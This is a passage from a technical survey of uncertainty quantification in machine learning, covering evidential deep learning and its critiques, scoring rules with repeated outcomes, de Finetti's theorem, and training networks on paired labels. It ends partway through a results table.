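$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim R}\big[-\hat p\log\theta-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,U) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,R^*) + \text{constant},$$

where $R^*$ has a density proportional to $\theta^{\hat p/\lambda}(1-\theta)^{(1-\hat p)/\lambda}$. The divergence is zero only at $R = R^*$, so the best report is

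$$R^* = \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(1+\frac{\hat p}{\lambda},\; 1+\frac{1-\hat p}{\lambda}\right).$$

The number of tosses does not appear in this formula. The best report is what a Bayesian would believe after $1/\lambda$ tosses, whether the coin was actually tossed ten times or ten thousand. The table gives the reported variance when exactly half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Bayesian with a uniform prior | Averaged loss, no penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.01 |
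|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.0024 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.0024 |

More data can even increase the reported uncertainty. With a weight of 0.01, one toss of a fair coin leads to Beta(101, 1) or Beta(1, 101), each with a variance of about 0.0001. After many tosses the report approaches Beta(51, 51), whose variance is about 25 times as large.

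For this penalised loss, Theorem 2 of Bengs and colleagues states that A2 fails if the weight is too large, because the report never becomes certain. Their Theorem 3 states that A1 fails if the weight is too small, because the report is certain from the start. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in both proofs. The penalty against a uniform distribution is minus the entropy of the report, and the proofs take the entropy of a single point to be 0 when it is minus infinity. A completely certain report therefore has an infinite penalty and is never the best one if the weight is positive, which undermines Theorem 3 but strengthens the conclusion of Theorem 2, since A2 fails for every positive weight.

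Bengs and colleagues also ran a simulation with the Brier score. They tossed a simulated coin between 10 and 100,000 times and searched for the report with the lowest loss among mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions. To measure its entropy they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, so a uniform report scores 9.967 bits and a single point scores 0. These are averages over ten runs for a fair coin:

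| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

The top row agrees with Theorem 1. Bengs and colleagues take the bottom row as support for Theorem 2, since the report is still some way from a single point after 100,000 tosses. They also note that a coin with a 5% chance of heads gives nearly the same entropies, so the weight affects the report far more than the coin does.

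But the entropies in the lower rows fall as tosses accumulate. If every toss carried its own penalty, they would not fall, and a weight of 10 would keep the report almost uniform, at about 9.97 bits, for any number of tosses. Apart from some noise in small samples, the entropies for weights of 0.1 and above depend only on the number of tosses divided by the weight. For example, a weight of 0.1 gives 4.87 bits at 1,000 tosses, and a weight of 10 gives the same at 100,000. A single penalty for the whole data set would produce this pattern, and with such a penalty the report does converge to certainty. So the simulation shows that the weight controls the spread, but it doesn't illustrate the failure of A2.

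Because a fixed weight is the problem, Bengs and colleagues consider reducing it as data accumulate. This works for a single coin, where a weight of $1/N$ turns $R^*$ into the Bayesian answer. They object that someone outside the model would then be setting its uncertainty. It is also hard to choose the weight in practice. For an image classifier, the relevant count is the number of training images that are informative about the image at hand. That number may be thousands for an ordinary photograph of a cat and close to zero for an unusual X-ray, and we can't work it out from the size of the data set.

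### Experiments with trained networks

Shen and colleagues extend the coin calculation to networks. They prove that several evidential methods with different motivations minimise the same quantity, and that each fits a fixed target given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. For the methods based on the log loss, the target is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter for each class is $1 + p/\lambda$, where $p$ is the true probability of that class.

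To test this, they trained evidential classifiers on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information between the label and the reported class probabilities on held-out data. As the samples grew, accuracy improved but the mutual information stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also changed with $\lambda$, even though the data did not.

The target depends only on a case's true class probabilities. If the network cannot distinguish some cases, the target depends on the average of their probabilities. A bag of fair coins therefore has the same target as a bag that is half two-headed and half two-tailed coins. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a network that cannot distinguish the coins learns to report a variance of 0.0024 for either bag, but the variance under the population standard is 0 for the fair coins and 0.25 for the mixed bag.

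Jürgens and colleagues compare evidential reports with a different standard, the reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions that an ordinary first-order classifier would make for a given case if it were retrained many times, each time on a new training set of the same size. Its spread measures how much the prediction depends on which data happened to be collected. In a simulation, the experimenter can do this retraining because they can generate new data as needed.

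They drew a number $x$ between 0 and 0.5 and generated a yes-or-no label whose true probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fell back as $x$ increased. Training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 cases, and they resampled each one 100 times to get the reference distribution. The evidential networks had the same two small hidden layers as the ordinary ones but output the two parameters of a beta distribution.

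Averaging the log loss over the report produced extremely narrow distributions. A penalty on low entropy widened them, but they still differed clearly from the reference, especially for values of $x$ above 0.5, where there were no training data. The distance from the reference was considerable at all six penalty weights, which ranged from 0 to 0.5.

Jürgens and colleagues also tested networks with a loss that scores only the mean of the reported beta distribution. The distribution's spread has no effect on this loss, and the spread varied widely across 40 training runs that used the same 1,000 cases and differed only in their random starting weights. When they instead averaged the loss over the reported distribution, its two parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. One would expect this if the best report is a single point, which a beta distribution can approach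 but not reach.

They interpret the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" that fixes the total uncertainty reported over the training set. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that some weight on the penalty gives the wrong answer in some case. Their simulation is better evidence, though it covers only one simple problem.

The reference distribution is also only one possible standard, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the ground truth. A classifier that can't distinguish two-headed coins from two-tailed ones will predict about a 50% chance of heads after almost any large training set. The reference variance is then close to zero, even though every prediction is off by about 50 percentage points. Matching the reference would therefore not, in general, satisfy either the belief standard or the population standard.

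### Deep evidential regression

When the outcome is a number rather than a class, the same idea leads to *deep evidential regression*, which Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced. They assume that the outcome follows a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The network reports a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a joint distribution over possible values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. It has four parameters: $\gamma$ is the best guess of the mean, $\nu$ says how many imaginary observations support that guess, $\alpha$ does the same for the variance, and $\beta$ sets the variance's scale. The two uncertainties are then

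$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The training loss has two parts. The main part is the negative log of the probability density that the report assigns to the observed outcome after averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The other is a penalty, $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which discourages claiming strong evidence where the prediction is poor.

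Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that this loss cannot determine all four numbers. The averaged distribution is a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is $\gamma$, $\alpha$ sets the heaviness of its tails, and its width is

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}}.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\nu$ affect the fit only through $w$, the network can change both without changing how well it predicts, as long as $w$ stays the same. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and $w = 3$. The aleatoric and epistemic variances then add up to 18, and $\nu$ determines the split. They are 16 and 2 if $\nu = 8$, 9 and 9 if $\nu = 1$, and 2 and 16 if $\nu = 1/8$. As with the coin, the outcomes determine only the total. The penalty favours small $\nu$, which assigns more and more of the total to epistemic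 uncertainty regardless of the data.

Meinert and colleagues repeated an experiment from the original paper with 50 random starts. They generated 1,000 points from the curve $y = x^3$ with $x$ between −4 and 4, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, but the supposed aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7. The epistemic estimate looked sensible, staying low where there were data and rising outside that range.

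They trace this success to how training proceeds. The penalty pushes $\nu$ down in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ ends up lowest where the network is slow to fit the curve. The "epistemic uncertainty" therefore mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. It can be useful for comparing regions, but its absolute size has no statistical meaning. Noise also causes large errors, so the estimate includes some aleatoric uncertainty when noise varies across the data.

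Meinert and colleagues propose using $w$ as the aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as a relative epistemic score. They also propose dividing the error in the penalty by $w$ to reduce the leak. Using $w$ as the aleatoric uncertainty corrects the noise estimate in their example, but the epistemic score remains a heuristic.

The results that made the method popular are consistent with this. Amini and colleagues report that on nine standard data sets it did at least as well as ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to obtain varied predictions. They measured the probability density given to the observed outcomes, which depends only on the t-distribution, and that distribution is the same however the total uncertainty is split.

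### Can the scores still rank unfamiliar inputs?

Users often need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. For instance, a system that passes strange inputs to a person works as long as those inputs get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary ones, even if the scores are meaningless as variances. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

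In Shen and colleagues' more detailed account, an evidential network works much like an existing type of detector that trains a classifier's raw outputs to be large on familiar inputs. The loss pushes the sum of the Dirichlet parameters towards a value near $1/\lambda$ on the training data. The sum often falls below that value on unfamiliar inputs, but the loss does not require this unless training includes examples of such inputs.

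In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each reduction in the weight from 0.1 down to 0.0001 improved detection on all four sets of unfamiliar images tested. But a weight of 0.0001 sets a target of about 10,000 imaginary observations for every familiar image, however little data the network has seen, so the network that best detects unfamiliar images also reports near certainty about every familiar one.

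The evidence that the rankings are good is mixed. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) compares methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means that the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its images from photographs of house numbers, the original evidential method scored 82.3 and dropout 78.4. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the evidential method scored 56.2 and dropout 71.8. But the evidential network classified only 46% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 66% for dropout, so its low score may partly reflect failed training rather than a bad measure of uncertainty.

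Later variants do much better. Yoon and Kim's own method, which mixes one Dirichlet distribution per class, scored 91.6 and 77.9 on the same two tests. But the part of its loss that fits the prediction to the label depends only on the mean of the mixture. Two further terms push other outputs towards the same label, so no term rewards the model for reporting an honest spread.

Even a good ranking of unfamiliar inputs does not show whether the X-ray with a 50% prediction is truly ambiguous or just hard for this network to read. The scan may resemble the training data in both cases, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would then give it a low score.

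### Recent repairs

Some recent work solves other problems in evidential training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), for example, shows that learning stalls on cases for which the network reports no evidence, because the gradients vanish there. Fixing this helps the network learn from hard examples, but it does not change which report has the lowest loss.

Liu and colleagues defend the approach by reinterpreting its output. In their Bayesian account, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights, and training a single network amounts to assuming there is none. They call the reported spread "distributional uncertainty" instead and accept that it need not vanish with unlimited data. Their theory is then consistent, but they give up the claim that the spread measures what the model has yet to learn.

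*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new objective from possibility theory, which grades how plausible each candidate is without requiring the grades to add up to one. It also ends with a Dirichlet distribution. The argument about single outcomes applies to any loss computed from one label, whatever theory it comes from. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It rewards spread-out reports and stops training early, before the reports can collapse to a point.

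In a more substantial change, Shen and colleagues train many ordinary classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions instead of fitting the labels. This *Bootstrap-Distill* method was among the best in their tests, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100, and its reported uncertainty did fall as the training data grew. It loses much of the saving in training compute, though the finished network still needs only one pass.

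## How much do repeated outcomes for the same case reveal?

Suppose a forecaster makes one report about a coin, and somebody then tosses the coin twice. If the true probability of heads is $\theta$, two independent tosses both land heads with probability $\theta^2$. The forecaster does not know $\theta$, so their probability for two heads is the average of $\theta^2$ over their belief. This equals $m^2 + v$, where $m$ is the mean prediction and $v$ is the epistemic variance, so the spread of the belief affects the prediction for two tosses, although it has no effect on the prediction for one.

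| Belief | Two heads | One of each | Two tails | Heads again after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certainly fair | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B: two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C: every bias equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from the others by Bayes' rule. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to an image that a network finds equally likely to belong to either of two classes. If seeing one person's label for the image would not change the network's prediction of the next person's, the image is ambiguous. If it would, the network is missing information. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives an example in which one agent is sure that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. They agree about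 any single toss, but their predictions for a run of tails differ more as the run gets longer. The first agent gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, and the second gives it 1/3.

### Scoring the spread with two tosses

Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two results, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Given $\theta$, both $y_1 - m$ and $y_2 - m$ have expected value $\theta - m$. The tosses are independent, so the expected product is $(\theta-m)^2$, and averaging over the belief gives

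$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-m)(y_2-m)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-m)^2\big] = v.$$

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecaster reports the expected value. If $m$ is known and the forecaster reports $u$, the expected loss from $\big(u-(y_1-m)(y_2-m)\big)^2$ is therefore lowest only at $u = v$. With $m = 1/2$, the product is 1/4 when the tosses match and −1/4 when they differ. Someone with belief A expects a match half the time, so their best report is 0. Someone with belief B always expects a match and should report 1/4. Under C, the tosses match two-thirds of the time, so the best report is 1/12. A single squared error includes aleatoric uncertainty, but multiplying the errors of two separate tosses removes it because the chance variation in one toss is independent of that in the other.

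The formula needs a mean that the forecaster can't influence. Suppose we instead put the forecaster's own reported mean $r$ into the product and add a Brier score to reward reporting it honestly. A forecaster who thinks the coin has two heads with probability 20% and two tails with probability 80% then does best by reporting a mean of about 32% instead of 20%. Moving $r$ towards 50% makes the product easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the small loss on the Brier score.

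Scoring the two reports separately avoids the problem. The forecaster states a probability of heads, $r$, and a probability of two heads, $s$, and each gets its own Brier score. Neither report affects the other's score, so the forecaster does best in expectation by reporting both honestly, and the epistemic variance is $s - r^2$. Any strictly proper score on the joint distribution of the pair also works, such as the log loss over the four possible sequences. Under that loss, a person with belief A who reports the pair probabilities for C has an expected loss of 2.085 bits, instead of 2 bits for reporting honestly. If they report those for B, their loss is infinite whenever the tosses differ.

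In *Elicitation for Aggregation*, Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) used two tosses to find out how much weight each forecaster deserves. In their example, Bob reports that a coin is fair and Carol reports odds of 10 to 1 on heads. Suppose both started from belief C and Carol has seen 19 heads and one tail. Bob would report 50% whether he had seen no tosses or 1,000 tosses that split evenly, but the pooled evidence would give heads a probability of 91% in the first case and 51% in the second.

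Their solution is to ask each person for the probability of heads and for the probability $b$ that two new tosses will match. For a belief in the beta family, the two parameters, which act as counts of heads and tails, add up to

$$n = \frac{1-b}{b-m^2-(1-m)^2}.$$

An ignorant Bob reports $b = 2/3$, so $n = 2$, which is belief C. After 1,000 tosses he reports about 0.5005, so $n = 1002$. If Bob's belief isn't a beta distribution, $n$ no longer has a meaning, but the two answers still give the correct epistemic variance. But the reward for precision becomes very small among experts. After 10,000 tosses the honest answer would be 0.50005, and reporting 0.5005 instead would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.0000002.

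Frongillo and colleagues also describe outcomes for which one observation is enough. Suppose birdwatchers predict how many birds will appear in a minute, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Someone sure that the average rate is 4 expects a variance of 4. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 expects a variance of 8, and the extra 4 is their epistemic variance. An ordinary score can elicit the mean and variance of the count, and therefore their difference. But this works only because the Poisson assumption fixes how much of the variance is aleatoric. If the birds arrive in flocks, counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and the calculation wrongly adds the excess to the epistemic variance. The method does not work for a coin toss, because any probability of heads is possible.

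### More tosses and more moments

With $k$ tosses, the forecaster's probability for a particular sequence containing $h$ heads is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\theta^h(1-\theta)^{k-h}\big].$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves powers of $\theta$ no higher than $k$, so the probability depends only on the first $k$ moments of the belief, $\mathbb{E}[\theta], \ldots, \mathbb{E}[\theta^k]$. Conversely, the probability that the first $j$ tosses all land heads is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^j]$. A strictly proper score on $k$ tosses therefore elicits only the first $k$ moments. Two beliefs that agree on those moments tie under every loss that uses $k$ tosses, just as A, B and C tie under every loss that uses one toss.

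For example, compare C with a new belief D, under which $\theta$ is either $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.211$ or $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.789$, with equal probability. Both beliefs have a mean of 1/2. Under D the true probability always lies $1/\sqrt{12}$ from the mean, so the variance is 1/12, as it is under C. Both are symmetric, so their third central moments (the average of $(\theta-\tfrac12)^3$) are zero. The fourth central moments finally differ:

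$$\text{C: } \int_0^1\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)^4 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{80}, \qquad \text{D: } \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{144}.$$

With three tosses, both beliefs give a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of heads. With four, the predictions separate:

| Heads in four tosses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Belief D | 19.4% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 22.2% | 19.4% |

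The difference is small. If a bag contained coins distributed as in C, we would have to toss about 540 of them four times each to expect odds of 20 to 1 against D.

The number of outcomes needed depends on what the report is for. Two are enough to determine the epistemic variance. The mutual information between the outcome and $\theta$ involves logarithms, so it depends on all the moments of the belief about $\theta$, and no fixed number of tosses determines it exactly for every belief. It is 0.28 bits for C and 0.26 bits for D, even though three tosses per coin cannot distinguish C from D.

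Tian and colleagues also show how to get close to their lower bound on the error, which is $1/(4t)$ with $t$ tosses per coin. They estimate the $j$-th moment by calculating what fraction of all sets of $j$ tosses of the same coin are all heads, then look for a distribution with matching moments. With enough coins, the error of this distribution is at most about $\pi/t$, whereas a histogram of each coin's observed frequency of heads can have an error of order $1/\sqrt t$. However, the number of coins needed for their guarantee grows exponentially with $t$.

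They used the method to test whether some dog litters have a greater tendency to be male than others, treating each litter as a coin and each puppy as a toss. From records of about 8,000 Norwegian litters, they selected those with at least ten puppies and estimated a first moment of 0.497 and a second moment of 0.249. The implied variance is about 0.002, and they conclude that the data are indistinguishable from every litter having a one-half probability of producing a male for each puppy. They could not have shown this from total counts of males and females, however large, without records of which puppies were siblings.

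### Multi-observation elicitation

Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, developed a general theory of losses that compare one report with several outcomes. They assume that the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and ask which properties of that distribution such a loss can elicit. The variance of a number, which takes two reported averages when the loss uses one outcome, takes a single reported number when it uses two. Half the squared difference between the outcomes has an expected value equal to the variance, so the following loss elicits it:

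$$\big(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\big)^2.$$

Observing more outcomes for the same case can greatly reduce how many numbers a model must report. Suppose a model predicts the diversity of species in a region, measured by the 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the species' squared probabilities. With one sighting per prediction, a loss cannot elicit the 2-norm unless the model reports as many numbers as it would need to describe the full distribution, which is 999 for 1,000 species. With two sightings, the model needs to report only the probability that both animals belong to the same species, because that probability is the sum of the squares.

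The same approach works for the $k$-norm, which uses $k$-th powers and a $k$-th root. The loss depends on whether $k$ outcomes all match, and the forecaster needs to report only one number. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that $k-1$ outcomes are not enough for a single smoothly varying report if there are at least three possible outcomes. For some other properties, reporting more numbers reduces how many outcomes the loss needs. For the fourth central moment, a forecaster can report one number if the loss uses four outcomes, or three numbers if it uses two. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) extends the theory to other measures of spread, including the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two outcomes.

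These results concern the distribution of outcomes for a case whose true probability is fixed. For a forecaster who is unsure of $\theta$, two tosses are dependent, because a first head makes a second more likely. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues remark that it is unclear whether their variance loss elicits anything natural when the two outcomes are dependent. For second-order beliefs, it elicits a natural quantity, the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ over the belief, because half the squared difference between the two outcomes has an expected value of $\theta(1-\theta)$ given $\theta$. This average is the aleatoric part of the expected Brier score, so subtracting it from the total, $m(1-m)$, again gives the epistemic variance.

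### Unlimited tosses and de Finetti's theorem

Any finite number of tosses leaves some beliefs tied, but an unlimited sequence leaves none. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many heads and tails it contains and not on their order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for every unlimited exchangeable sequence of two-valued outcomes, there is exactly one second-order distribution $Q$ for which

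$$P(\text{a particular sequence with } h \text{ heads and } t \text{ tails}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\theta^h(1-\theta)^t\big].$$

Only one $Q$ fits the predictions. The probability of $k$ heads in a row is the $k$-th moment of $Q$, so the predictions for all $k$ fix every moment. The moments of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 fix the whole distribution, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on that interval as closely as we like.

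It is more surprising that some $Q$ always exists, because the forecaster doesn't have to start with the idea of a true probability. If they have consistent opinions about future tosses and consider the order irrelevant, they make the same predictions as someone with a second-order belief about $\theta$, the long-run frequency of heads.

The belief standard of honesty, on which a report should equal the reporter's own belief, is much less mysterious when a case can be repeated. A second-order belief about such a case is equivalent to a set of predictions about observable outcomes, which proper scoring rules can reward. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) concludes that epistemic uncertainty about $\theta$ comes entirely from outcomes not yet observed, because the complete sequence of outcomes would determine $\theta$.

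*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this view to networks that predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. The log loss on a whole sequence is the sum of the losses on these predictions, so ordinary sequence training rewards a network for learning from earlier outcomes at the right speed. During a run of heads, a forecaster with belief A keeps giving heads a probability of 1/2. One with belief C gives it 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5. One with belief D matches C on the first three flips but gives heads 7/9 on the fourth.

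The theorem requires a sequence that could continue without limit. Suppose someone draws two cards without replacement from a pile of one red card and one black card. The order is irrelevant, but the colours always differ, and no second-order belief implies that. The formula for epistemic variance would give −1/4. A model that reports probabilities for pairs can therefore give a report that corresponds to no belief about $\theta$.

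### What counts as a repeated outcome

All of these results depend on three conditions:

- Given the case, the outcomes are independent and have the same true probability.
- The outcomes come from the process that the model is meant to predict, not from the model.
- The case is repeatable, so that more than one outcome can occur for it.

Copying a label is the easiest way to break the independence condition. Suppose a data set has one toss per coin, and somebody makes pairs by recording each result twice. Every pair is then two heads or two tails, even if all the coins are fair, so the data look exactly like two real tosses of each coin from a bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins. In the formula, the product of two errors becomes a squared error, whose expected value is $m(1-m)$, the total uncertainty. A model trained on the copies therefore learns to report all of its uncertainty as epistemic.

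Johnson and colleagues, who train models on real pairs, include a baseline with the equivalent mistake. It uses $m(1-m)$ from an ordinary classifier as the epistemic variance, which would be right only if every image had one certain label. On photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, the baseline's estimates, summed over ten classes, averaged 0.142, while the actual squared error of its probabilities was 0.065.

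If the second label copies the first with probability $c$ and is otherwise independent, the expected product is $v + c\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so the error is proportional to $c$. For a fair coin, 10% copying creates a false epistemic variance of 0.025. X-ray labels could have this error if the second doctor has read the first doctor's notes.

Whether two labels are independent can also depend on how we define the case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats each label as the answer of an annotator drawn at random from a pool. Disagreement within the pool is aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about the pool's overall opinion is epistemic. Suppose half the pool would always answer yes to some question and the other half would always answer no. The answers of two separately drawn annotators are then like two tosses of a fair coin. But if the same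 annotator answers twice, the answers always match, and we would wrongly conclude that the pool is unanimous and that we just don't know which answer it gives.

Samples from the model itself violate the second condition. Suppose a model gives a two-headed coin a 50% chance of heads, and we simulate two tosses from that prediction. They match half the time, so the estimated epistemic variance is zero, although the true chance of heads is 100%. Sampling several answers from a language model likewise shows how much its own answers vary, not how much the true ones do. But samples from a model are valid outcomes when the task is to predict that model. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of training a small model to imitate a large one, where the large model can supply as many independent answers per question as the trainer wants.

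The third condition rules out many of the predictions that people care about most. Nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient in the same state to see how often the patient recovers. Asking five doctors whether the patient will recover only gives five opinions about a single outcome. Some medical outcomes are closer to repeatable. Tian and colleagues suggest recording whether each person catches flu in each of five years, but they have to assume that the years are independent, and an infection one year may give some immunity the next.

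One could instead use a second patient with the same medical record. This is valid if a case means "a patient with this record", but then any differences between such patients count as aleatoric, even if a better test could detect them. If a case means the individual patient, the pair is invalid, and the error is in the opposite direction from copying. For example, paired tosses of *different* coins from the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins match only half the time, as they would for fair coins, so all of the uncertainty looks aleatoric.

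Pairing similar cases can still approximate repeated outcomes reasonably well when their true probabilities are close, though a single outcome per case cannot confirm that they are. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues tested this for the variance of a numerical outcome. They generated points along a sine curve, added noise with a constant variance of 1, and treated neighbouring points as repeated outcomes. With enough data, their two-outcome loss estimated the variance much better than fitting straight lines to the mean and the mean square, both of which are curved. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) develops the theory of training with such losses.

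## How are models trained on repeated outcomes, and how well does it work?

Two independent outcomes for the same case reveal epistemic variance, so a network trained on such pairs can learn to report it. Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method that requires little change to ordinary practice. They collect two responses to each input, such as labels from two annotators, and train a network with the log loss to predict both.

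### Predicting pairs

For an input $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = -\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid y_1, x).$$

The network predicts one of two responses from the input alone, then predicts the other from the input and the first response. Johnson and colleagues call the second step cheating because it resembles a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which improves the student's guess only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

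Suppose a network predicts two tosses of a coin drawn from a bag, and it cannot tell the coins in the bag apart. If every coin is fair, the first toss doesn't help predict the second, and the lowest possible average loss is 2 bits per pair. If half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, the first toss determines the second, and the lowest loss is 1 bit. A network that ignored the first toss could do no better than 2 bits with either bag, so training rewards the network for using that toss only when it lacks information about the coin.

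Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, in every group of cases it treats alike, its mean prediction equals the average true probability and its reported epistemic variance equals the actual variance of the true probabilities. With more than two possible outcomes, the model must also report how the probabilities of different outcomes vary together. This is a version of the population standard, and it is much stricter than Hoarau's criterion, which covers only the mean.

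Second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs (their Theorem 3.2). For coins, the probability of two heads is the epistemic variance plus the square of the mean, so a model with the right mean has the right variance exactly when it has the right probability of two heads. With more than two possible outcomes, each covariance is the probability of the pair minus the product of the two means.

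The equivalence means that any technique for calibrating an ordinary classifier can also produce honest epistemic variances, if the data contain pairs of outcomes. But a calibrated report can still be uninformative. A network that gave every coin the same mean and variance could be perfectly second-order calibrated. The log loss is lower for a network that distinguishes more coins, because its predictions fit the pairs better.

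Once training is over, the method no longer needs a second person. To assess an answer $y$, the network first gives its probability $m$ from the input alone. It then sees $y$ as if a real respondent had given it, and gives the probability $q$ that a second respondent would also answer $y$. The predicted probability of the answer occurring twice is $mq$, so the epistemic variance is

$$v = mq - m^2 = m(q - m).$$

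This estimates how much a real response would change the network's prediction, using what the network learned from real pairs rather than a comparison of its own samples.

### A bound on false answers

A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so even a correct answer may have a tiny probability. Johnson and colleagues therefore also use a ratio, $C = m/q$, which they call epistemic confidence. $C$ is 1 if seeing the answer makes no difference, and 0.1 if seeing it makes the model ten times as likely to give that answer again.

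The table applies both formulas to three bags of coins that a calibrated network cannot tell apart, with "heads" as the answer.

| Bag | $m$ | $q$ | Variance $v$ | Confidence $C$ | Coins that can never land heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Half |
| Every bias equally common | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 3/4 | None |

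Their Theorem 4.5 uses $C$ to limit how often a model gives an answer whose true probability is zero, which they call a statistical hallucination. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the rate of such answers is at most one minus the average value of $C$ over the answers it gives. For a single group the proof takes one line. Let $\theta$ now be the true probability of the answer, which varies across the group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

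$$m^2 = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[\theta^2]\; P(\theta > 0) = mq\; P(\theta > 0),$$

so $P(\theta > 0)$ is at least $m/q$. The bound is exact for the two-sided coins, where it allows half of the coins to be incapable of landing heads. It is loose for the third bag, where it allows a quarter although no coin is. To keep the rate below 5%, a system can simply decline to answer whenever $C$ is below 0.95.

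A statistical hallucination is an answer that the source of the training data would never give, which is not quite the same as a false answer. If 10% of the people who supplied the responses share a misconception, its true probability as a response is 10%. A model that has learned this probability exactly can repeat the misconception with a confidence ratio of 1.

### Photographs with many labels

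Johnson and colleagues tested the variances on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by more than 50 people. They used the frequency of each label as an estimate of its true probability, which let them measure how far off each prediction was. They trained the networks first on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half.

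The pair networks output a ten-by-ten table of probabilities, one for each pair of labels. The competing methods were given the same two labels as separate examples, so the pair networks had no extra labels. One pair network had a standard design. The other used SNGP, in which the last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data.

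The main measure, second-order calibration error, is the average gap between reported variance and actual squared error over groups of images with similar reported variances. The harder variant adds extra classes to make the labels more random and scrambles the central pixels to make the images harder to learn. All figures are summed over the classes and averaged over eight training runs.

| Method | Error | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Error, harder variant | Reported variance, harder | Actual squared error, harder |
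|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
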